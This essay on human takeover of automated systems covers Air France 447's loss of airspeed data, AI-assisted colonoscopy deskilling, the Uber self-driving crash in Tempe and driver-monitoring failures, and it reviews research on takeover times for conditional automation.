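Airbus and Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the pilots switch off the automatic systems, set the nose angle and thrust to known values, and then look up more exact figures in a table. The crew noticed that they had lost their speed readings but never called for the procedure. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, and on the right for about a minute at most. In its degraded mode the aircraft still stayed nearly level when nobody moved the stick forward or back. If the flying pilot had kept the wings level and otherwise changed little, the flight would probably have continued, but he would have had to understand the failure to know that.

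BEA compared 17 similar losses of airspeed readings and found that those crews also had difficulty analysing the situation and rarely used the procedure. Many heard a stall warning that they thought did not fit the situation. Yet in the incidents known before the accident, no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path. Pilots could usually survive this takeover without diagnosing the fault, as long as their first control inputs were gentle.

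That record gave the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities false reassurance. They knew that ice could block the probes, but they regarded the procedure as adequate protection and did not ask whether crews were using it. Air France had begun replacing the probes on its A330 and A340 fleet in April 2009 and modified the first aircraft two days before the accident.

### A stick that worked differently in two directions

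The change of control mode gave the pilots a second unfamiliar task. In normal mode, moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll, and the computers work out how far to move the control surfaces. After the change on flight 447, the stick moved the roll surfaces directly, so the same input had a different effect than it would have had a few seconds earlier. The flying pilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop, and his corrections kept the aircraft rolling from side to side.

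The stick controlled pitch almost as before, so the pilot had to correct the roll actively while making only small pitch inputs. BEA suggested that he may have had trouble doing both at once, and that this may partly explain his strong pulls on the stick.

The degraded mode also removed a cue that most other aircraft provide. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed fall has to keep pulling the stick further back to stay level, and can feel the stall approaching. The A330 compensates automatically. During the long stall warning, its adjustable tailplane began to move from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed. In this mode the aircraft could slow down and stall without any movement of the stick. The screen showed that protections had been lost, but not clearly which ones remained.

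### Surprise and startle

Psychologists distinguish surprise, which occurs when events contradict what a person expected, from startle, the fast bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus. Startle can make the hand jerk within a fraction of a second. Surprise lasts longer, because the person has to give up one understanding of the situation and build another. The BEA used the term "startle effect" for both the abrupt first inputs and the confusion that followed.

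Surprise narrowed each copilot's attention. The flying pilot concentrated on the roll, while the monitoring pilot read out messages in no clear order and then switched data sources to try to restore his colleague's display. The switch prolonged the loss of the right-hand speed reading, which was about to recover. Each man was doing a reasonable part of the job, but for much of the time nobody was watching the nose angle or the climb. The A330's sidesticks also move independently and are hard to see from the other seat, so the monitoring pilot could not easily see how far his colleague was pulling back.

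The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told the flying pilot to go down. The nose came down for a while, and the monitoring pilot may have thought the problem was solved. He then went back to working on the fault. This was the nearest the crew came to a recovery, and it failed partly because he hadn't named a pitch or an altitude to aim for.

Measuring takeover time would not have revealed any of this. The flying pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls, and he was moving the stick within seconds, which is an excellent takeover time.

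BEA considered the two pilots' surprise normal and thought that other crews might well have ignored the first stall warning. It also criticised the assumption behind the whole safety design, that a crew will always control the flight path first and then diagnose the fault. When a crew can no longer do either, the procedures are of no use, because the crew has to diagnose the fault to choose the right one.

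### Skills the pilots had lost and skills they never had

Bainbridge worried that manual skill fades without use and that later operators may never acquire it. Both worries apply to flight 447. Long-haul pilots make few landings and spend most of each flight on autopilot. The monitoring pilot had landed nine times in six months, and before the outward flight to Rio he had not landed an A330 since early March. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting ability.

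Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. The accident is therefore better evidence of a gap in training than of a decline in ability, because the copilots had never learned the skills they needed.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a more direct test of skill fading. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator with three levels of automation. In one condition they used the automatic systems. In another they steered by hand but still followed the flight director's guidance. In the third they had neither, and had to work out from the raw instruments where they were and what to do next. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers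 measured the share of tasks on which pilots strayed significantly from their speed, altitude or course at least once.

*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reported that hand control and instrument scanning held up well, even among pilots who said they seldom practised. Mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had suffered more. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, told Inside Science that the more worrying problems appeared when pilots without automation had to build a picture of the flight, rely on it and keep it up to date. Research in the 1970s had similarly found that, after breaks from flying, well-learned hand skills lasted while memory for procedures and spatial awareness faded within months.

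The study tested sixteen pilots and did not measure how they flew before they used automation, so it cannot show how much skill each of them had lost. Its result does match Endsley and Kiris's explanation for slow recovery in the laboratory, which is that people lose track of the situation when a machine makes the choices. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' mental skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation flies. If so, steering by hand for an hour with the flight director on would exercise the skills that least need practice.

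On flight 447, both manual and cognitive skills failed. The flying pilot's inputs were far too large, which the simulator study of experienced pilots in ordinary manoeuvres would not have predicted. But that study would lead one to expect the crew's inability to work out what was happening, which kept them from correcting those inputs.

### Colonoscopies without AI

A hospital study tested for a loss of skill outside aviation, in conditions where no equipment fails. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used AI to mark possible polyps on the video image examined the bowel without the AI. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

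The researchers studied four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which chance partly determined which examinations used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be small or very large. Newspapers reported the drop as a share of the original rate, about 20 per cent. In a model that adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after AI arrived (an odds ratio of 0.69). The unadjusted figures give a ratio of about 0.73, so differences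 in age and sex between the two groups do not explain the fall.

Workload, staffing or the patients' health may have changed over the winter and contributed to the decline. Randomly assigning examinations after AI was introduced makes the later ones with and without AI comparable with each other, but not with those from earlier months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Scimex noted that the researchers themselves stressed the limits of an observational study.

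Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less thoroughly because they had grown used to a machine prompting them. "Deskilling" may be the wrong name for this. They had used the system for a few months at most, which seems too short for experts to forget what an adenoma looks like. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance. The habit might disappear after a reminder, whereas a lost skill would need retraining, and comparing detection rates doesn't show which one caused the fall.

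*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, calls the study a reassuring sign that doctors may learn from working with such a system. The Polish result is therefore a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it does not yet prove that AI erodes that performance. Patients can still benefit overall, since AI has repeatedly raised detection in trials while it is in use.

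Endoscopists working without AI also have an easier handover than the copilots did, because they know from the start that the system is off and can take their time. If their detection rate did fall because of AI, it fell without any surprise or false information.

### What aviation changed

All three pilots of flight 447 had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, the flying pilot only four months before the accident. But they knew the scenario in advance, and it was set at low altitude, without the many messages they received over the Atlantic. BEA thought these differences helped explain why they did not connect the failure with the procedure.

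In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session in which pilots practised flying at high altitude in the degraded control mode, responding to a stall warning and landing without speed readings. In 2010 the airline also required captains to name their relief explicitly. BEA asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for regular training in manual handling near the stall, including at high altitude, and for exercises that pilots could not predict. Its recommendations on the aircraft included a review of the 60-knot cut-off for the stall warning, a dedicated message when the computers reject the speed data, and a study of whether cockpits should display the angle of attack. European and US regulators have since required airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from upsets.

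There are good reasons to expect such training to help, but accident statistics can hardly show how much. Accidents like flight 447 are very rare, and Air France had replaced the probe model involved on all its A330s and A340s by 11 June 2009. Fewer blocked probes would mean fewer accidents even if pilots had learned nothing. A better test would be to give trained and untrained crews a failure that neither group had seen, without telling them in advance, and compare how they flew.

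The design of the exercises matters as much as the number of hours. Pilots who repeat one known failure may learn little beyond that scenario. The simulator results suggest that pilots should also practise with the guidance switched off, so that they have to work out for themselves what the aircraft is doing. Surprise is harder to train for, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Instructors can vary the failure and its timing, but they cannot reproduce the hours of quiet cruise that can precede a real one.

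### Waking a pilot to take over

The captain of flight 447 also came into the emergency without having seen it develop. The monitoring pilot began calling him about two seconds before the long stall warning, and he reached the cockpit less than a minute later. The aircraft was close to the altitude at which he had left it, but it was falling at 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stopped within seconds of his arrival. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, but he never identified the stall. He would have had to question them to understand what had happened, and BEA concluded that the situation was too urgent for that.

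Manufacturers have proposed reducing the number of pilots airlines need for long-haul flights by letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. An EASA study of these "extended minimum-crew operations" concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that they would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. One of its concerns was sleep inertia, the period of poor alertness and slow thinking after waking. A resting pilot called to an emergency would have to overcome it before starting to understand the situation, and the pilot on duty might be incapacitated and unable to explain anything. On flight 447, a pilot woken when the autopilot disconnected would have had 46 seconds to wake up, reach the seat and find out what was wrong before the continuous stall warning began.

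## The Uber test car in Tempe: a driver with nothing to do but watch

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which was doing all the driving. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency, but she did not look up from her phone until about a second before the impact.

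When the autopilot of flight 447 disconnected, the pilots knew at once that they had to fly. The operator in Tempe got no signal until it was too late to act, so she had to notice for herself that she needed to take over. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States, and it had both the system's data and video of the operator.

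### The last six seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at 71 kilometres an hour, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
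| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to drive along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still, then expected to ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
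| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around it; a one-second block on braking begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Block ends; sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how that kind of object usually moves. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It might have predicted the crossing if it had consistently classified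 her as a pedestrian, but it never did, and its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

Uber's engineers deliberately blocked braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision needed harder braking than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than 5 metres per second cubed, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, although the system gave her no alert. If the system still could not avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, but did not brake hard to soften the impact.

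Removing the one-second block would probably not have been enough to save Herzberg. When the block began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres left. If the brakes had reached the system's limit instantly, the speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres an hour.

Because the system limited how quickly braking force could build up, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, longer than the time left before impact. The car would still have been travelling at roughly 50 to 55 kilometres an hour when it hit the pedestrian. The real chance to avoid the collision was in the preceding four seconds, while the system kept reclassifying her.

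The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes the result look better than it should. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a moving dummy, and the same model of Volvo either stopped in time or slowed substantially. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on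 the braking priorities, and left Volvo's system on.

### How long a watchful operator would have had

The car's video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the video shows. In a test, a police officer driving the car saw a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. He was driving at about 8 kilometres an hour and knew what to look for, so the test is weak evidence of how far an ordinary driver could have seen.

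NTSB investigators used a stricter test. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 74 metres ahead, in the part of the road that a driver normally scans. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond. Braking as hard as the road allowed, the car needed about 21 metres to stop. At the speed it was travelling, it covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. By the time the operator looked up, even an instant reaction would have been too late to stop the car before it hit Herzberg.

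That estimate is for an attentive driver. A supervisor has a harder task, because she also has to judge whether the car will deal with the hazard itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. If an operator expects the car to brake at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, she expects it to start about 65 metres from the pedestrian. Until then, she can't infer anything from the fact that it isn't braking. The last point at which she can brake and still stop in time is 21 metres away from the pedestrian. Between those two points she has 2.2 seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it won't, and press the pedal. Nothing in the car showed the operator what the system had detected or what it was about to do.

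About 19 minutes before the crash, the driver took control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, while her phone was already streaming a television programme. This suggests that the critical weakness was noticing the need to act, although a three-second response in ordinary driving does not show that she would have braked for Herzberg after a warning.

### Why constant watching fails

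The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

Psychologists have studied how people get worse at watching over long periods since the 1940s. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. This happened 12 times in each half-hour. Participants missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half-hour, about one in four in the second, and slightly more after that. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and have since observed it in people who supervise semi-automated trains, industrial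 processes and computer networks.

Complacency, the tendency to check a system less because it usually works, fits the Tempe operator's behaviour better than the vigilance decrement, in which people who try to watch gradually miss more. The decrement alone does not explain the crash, because she had put her phone in place before she left the garage.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency with a simulated flying task. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines and corrected faults. Occasionally it missed a fault, which the participant had to catch. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and rose or fell every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistent were much worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

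Participants in a second experiment, who had only the engines to watch, detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This result complicates the NTSB investigators' conclusion that research consistently finds people "very poor" at monitoring automation. People can monitor automation well in a short session when failures keep occurring and nothing else needs their attention. An operator on a test route works for hours, may go months without a dangerous failure, and has other things to attend to.

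The operator in Tempe chose her most serious distraction, her phone, but Uber had also given her a second task. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. Her tablet had no alerts and she made no entries in the 19 minutes before the crash, so the note-taking did not distract her that night. But operators working alone still had to look away from the road occasionally, and she no longer had a colleague beside her who might have noticed the phone.

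### Better systems get less scrutiny

An operator learns how much to trust a system mainly from her own experience, which is poor evidence about rare failures. This one had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Suppose a system fails dangerously on one lap in 25, which would be an appalling record. It would still give an operator 73 clean laps in a row about one time in 20, because

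(24/25)⁷³ ≈ 0.05.

Now suppose the system improves until it fails once in 50,000 laps, about the number Uber's fleet had driven on that route. An operator who drives 1,000 laps has only a 2 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Each look at the road takes some effort and almost never reveals anything she has to correct. She gets steadily more evidence that watching is unnecessary, and no practice at taking over when the system fails. NTSB investigators cited research that found people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

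More experience with the system doesn't prevent this. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. The operator in Tempe had three weeks of training, including exercises with motorised pedestrian dummies, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

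### Who took the blame

The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but by law does not assign fault. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

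Investigators found that the Uber division running the tests had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Fortune (2019) reported that cutting each crew to one person let Uber run more cars, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A second observer would have helped. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away only about a ninth of the time. In practice the same quiet drive would dull both people's attention, but each could also remind the other to look up.

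Uber also knew that some operators used their phones while driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers looked at video from the cars and caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use. They fired nine and retrained nine. But they checked rarely, usually after someone reported a problem, and NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. Arizona had no process for judging a company's safety plan before testing began, and still had none when the investigation ended 20 months after the crash. Federal regulators asked companies only for voluntary self-assessments.

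Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with this crash. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest person tends to take the blame, even if they had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Her first example is Three Mile Island, where newspapers reported human error although the control room had no direct display of the water level, which the operators needed to know. She makes a similar case about the pilots of flight 447.

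The argument fits Tempe less well than Three Mile Island. The operator had a working brake pedal, a clear view and, by the investigators' estimate, at least two seconds to act. Uber paid her to watch the road, and she knew the rules forbade using a phone. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB vice chairman, stressed this in a separate statement. A test driver who agrees to watch the road has more responsibility than a front-seat passenger, and other people on the road depend on her to do it.

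But Landsberg called the crash predictable and accused Uber's managers of complacency too. An employer who knows people do a job unreliably, and has already caught 18 of them failing at it, cannot treat their promise to do it as a safety system. The operator was responsible for using her phone, but that doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for having no safeguard in place when she did. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

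### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Since then, many people have bought cars with level 2 automation, and they have to watch the road in a similar way, but without training. The NTSB had already blamed inattention and overreliance on automation for two Tesla crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, examined Tesla's Autopilot on a larger scale, starting with crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it had identified 467 relevant crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. These figures suggest that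 many of the drivers had time to act and were not watching. They cover only crashes, so they can't be used to tell how often drivers took over successfully or whether Autopilot made crashes more common.

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at night. In San Antonio, the driver was probably looking at the navigation screen when the car hit a stopped Honda at 120 kilometres an hour, killing its driver. In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking and was probably using her phone hit two stopped cars at 117 kilometres an hour in a work zone with a limit of 72, killing the drivers of both. Data from the two crashes show that neither the Ford drivers nor their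 cars braked or steered before impact.

The hazard may have come into view later than in many of the Tesla crashes. In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicle only moments before the Ford hit it, and could have hidden the vehicle until then. Both swerving drivers avoided the stopped vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive driver in the Ford would have had a chance to react, with the swerve as a warning, but a driver who was looking away had little time to look up and work out what was happening.

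Ford's engineers had made a choice much like Uber's. Above 105 kilometres an hour, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a bridge could cause a rear-end crash. Automatic emergency braking was the back-up, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to react reliably at that speed in the dark. The driver therefore had to watch for stopped vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention the 105 km/h limit, so even a driver who had read it carefully would not have known when to watch most closely.

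In Philadelphia, too, the driver was blamed first. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was still waiting for a trial date. Alcohol makes her responsibility easier to establish than the Tempe operator's. But the NTSB also criticised Ford, because BlueCruise let drivers set a speed up to 32 kilometres an hour above the limit and kept working in zones with reduced limits.

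### Cameras that watch the driver

If drivers are bad at watching the road, a camera can monitor them. BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes and head with a camera on the steering column, and it sounds an alert after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, the car travels 167 metres in that time.

NTSB investigators found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could look at a screen for four seconds, look up for a moment and look down again without getting an alert. The driver in San Antonio had repeatedly looked away, with only brief glances at the road. The investigators recommended that Ford add up short distractions over a longer period.

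In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, but only seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. Her final look lasted about five seconds, so Ford's timer would have sounded at roughly the moment she looked up on her own. A system that counted her total time looking down would have detected her inattention much earlier in the drive.

The second weakness is harder to fix. In Philadelphia, the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Better software might recognise the phone, but a driver can also look straight at the road while thinking about something else. Merat and colleagues argued that monitoring means understanding how a situation will develop, which gaze direction can't establish. A gaze camera can therefore rule out some kinds of inattention but can't confirm that the driver would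 notice a stopped car.

Cameras are still worth having, because the failures in these crashes were obvious. Live monitoring would easily have caught an operator looking down for a third of her drive. Uber introduced live monitoring when it resumed testing in December 2018, along with a second person in each car and a top speed of 40 kilometres an hour. Researchers cannot tell from crash investigations how much alerts improve a driver's chance of detecting a hazard. They would have to compare drivers with and without alerts in the same emergency, and measure when they brake as well as where they look.

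In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), operators who supervise test vehicles in Singapore reject the belief that they "sit there and do nothing". Their work includes giving feedback on the vehicle's performance and learning to drive from the left-hand seat, in a country where drivers normally sit on the right. Giving feedback may keep them more engaged than watching alone, provided they can do it without looking away from the road. The unfamiliar seat adds a difficulty, because an operator who rarely drives the vehicle by hand would have to steer it from that side in an emergency.

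## Takeover requests in cars that let the driver look away

The operator in Tempe had to watch the road, though she almost never had to intervene. Conditional automation (SAE level 3) removes the duty to watch the road. In a motorway traffic jam, for instance, the driver may watch a film or answer emails, but must stay awake and respond to a takeover request.

Carmakers and regulators have to decide how early the request must come, and that depends on how long drivers need.

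### Responding, responding well and driving steadily

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define the start of manual driving in two ways. Some use the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel or press a button. Others use the first conscious steering or braking, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. The reviewers chose the second definition because moving the hands into place is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time whatever the situation.

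Researchers judge takeover quality by how close the car came to a collision, how hard the driver braked or steered, and how the driver felt about it. The review lists 38 such indicators. There is no agreed standard, and some of the indicators conflict. For example, braking hard keeps the car well clear of the obstacle ahead, which scores well on one measure, but it may force the car behind to brake hard too.

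Drivers take much longer to steer steadily again than to respond to a takeover request. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers in a University of Leeds simulator travelled along a motorway at about 112 kilometres an hour. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. On both drives, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds before they held their position in the lane steadily. At that speed, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time.

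The drivers' eyes also moved around more in the first minute after the switch-off when their own inattention had triggered it. Merat and her co-authors attribute the steadier result on the six-minute schedule to drivers expecting the switch-off. They may be right, but drivers in the inattention-triggered drive were also looking elsewhere when control came back, so the comparison can't separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction.

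### What makes drivers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It combines 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and includes 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which allowed the meta-analysts to estimate what each change does.

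| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
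| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five studies or fewer.

A handheld device delays a takeover more than a film on a fixed screen does, because the driver has to put the device down and move an arm back to the wheel. This movement can take longer than hearing and understanding the request. Traffic also slows takeovers, because drivers look around before they act. In one experiment tabulated in the 2026 review, young drivers took over in 2.58 seconds on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Age made no consistent difference in the meta-analysis, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more careful to respond promptly.

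Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Because it predicts the logarithm of takeover time, the effects multiply instead of adding up. The baseline is a driver with a hands-free visual task, an audible request, an urgent situation and no other road users to consider, who takes 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, having to take other road users into account by 1.20, and a situation without urgency by 1.59. With all three,

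2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59 ≈ 5.2 seconds.

Lack of urgency is the biggest factor in these average takeover times. Drivers who have more time use more of it, to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a long takeover time may reflect caution more than inability. The averages therefore don't show how fast a driver could have responded in an emergency.

The averages also leave out some of the worst cases, because participants who never responded to the request had no takeover time to include. The meta-analysts warned against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a general time budget, since crashes depend on rare extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

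### Drivers who set their own pace

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied ordinary takeovers, such as the one before a motorway exit. Most researchers put an obstacle in front of the car, so their participants had to hurry, but this study had no obstacle. The 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and took back control when the car prompted them. They responded more slowly when reading, and their response times varied more.

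The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that some drivers took back control in 1.9 seconds, while others needed up to 25.7. Neville Stanton, one of the researchers, said designers have to accommodate the whole range, not just the mean or median. The slowest driver may have been able to act sooner, because drivers were told to respond only when they felt it was safe. But a driver who has been given no sign of danger may well wait in the same way on a real road.

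Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the exercise on British motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, against 4.56 in the simulator, and the slowest response was 15.4 seconds, against 25.75. The real road may not be the reason for the faster responses, because the two groups had different tasks. The simulator drivers could take over only by pressing a button on a touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake or steer. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training, had a safety driver sitting beside them, and were supposed to supervise their car, which was level 2.

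Eriksson and his co-authors reported strong correlations between takeover times in the simulator and on the road, and concluded that simulators are a valid tool for comparing conditions. But they calculated the correlations after sorting the times in each group from fastest to slowest, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The correlations therefore show that the times had a similar spread, but not that a person who is slow in the simulator will also be slow on the road.

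Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis took place in a real car. Participants in a simulator know that they cannot get hurt, so they may respond more slowly. But they also get far more practice than an owner would. In the Southampton experiments a prompt came every 30 to 45 seconds, and the meta-analysis shows that drivers are about a second faster after just one previous takeover. The owner of a reliable level 3 car might receive an unexpected request only a few times a year. Real takeovers could therefore be either faster or slower than simulated ones.

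### When a faster response is a worse one

Drivers respond sooner when the time budget is shorter, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. In an experiment included in the 2026 review, drivers travelling at 120 kilometres an hour took over after 2.89 seconds on average when they had a seven-second budget, and after 2.10 seconds when they had five. The five-second group therefore had only 2.9 seconds left before the obstacle, compared with 4.1 for the seven-second group, a difference of about 40 metres of road.

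Drivers under such pressure tend to brake or steer too hard. Eriksson warned designers against adopting the emergency experiments' budget of about seven seconds for everyday use. A sudden swerve may be acceptable to avoid a crash, but on a clear motorway it creates a new danger for other road users.

Drivers who know more about the traffic might escape this trade-off and take over both sooner and better. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) tested how far situation awareness accounts for the differences between drivers. Its 57 participants each took over nine times in a simulator, seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash site. Beforehand, they did memory tasks of varying difficulty, in traffic that ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Discarding faulty runs left 466 takeovers.

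The researchers measured situation awareness with questionnaires and eye tracking. They measured spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds what the task demands, from the participants' own ratings and from where they looked. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict each driver's responses and checked how much each kind of information reduced its errors.

Situation awareness helped to predict drivers' first reactions. Those who had glanced at the road more often and felt more alert looked up and pressed the button sooner. Adding situation awareness to basic facts about the driver cut the typical error in predicting takeover time by 5.6 per cent, while adding spare capacity cut it by 11.8 per cent. Once the model included spare capacity, adding situation awareness made no significant difference. Spare capacity also influenced takeover quality more overall.

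A driver may know roughly what is happening and still take over late or badly because the situation is too demanding. If so, a display that keeps drivers informed about the traffic will get their eyes back on the road sooner but may do less to improve how they then respond. Simpler traffic, or a car that has already slowed down, might help more.

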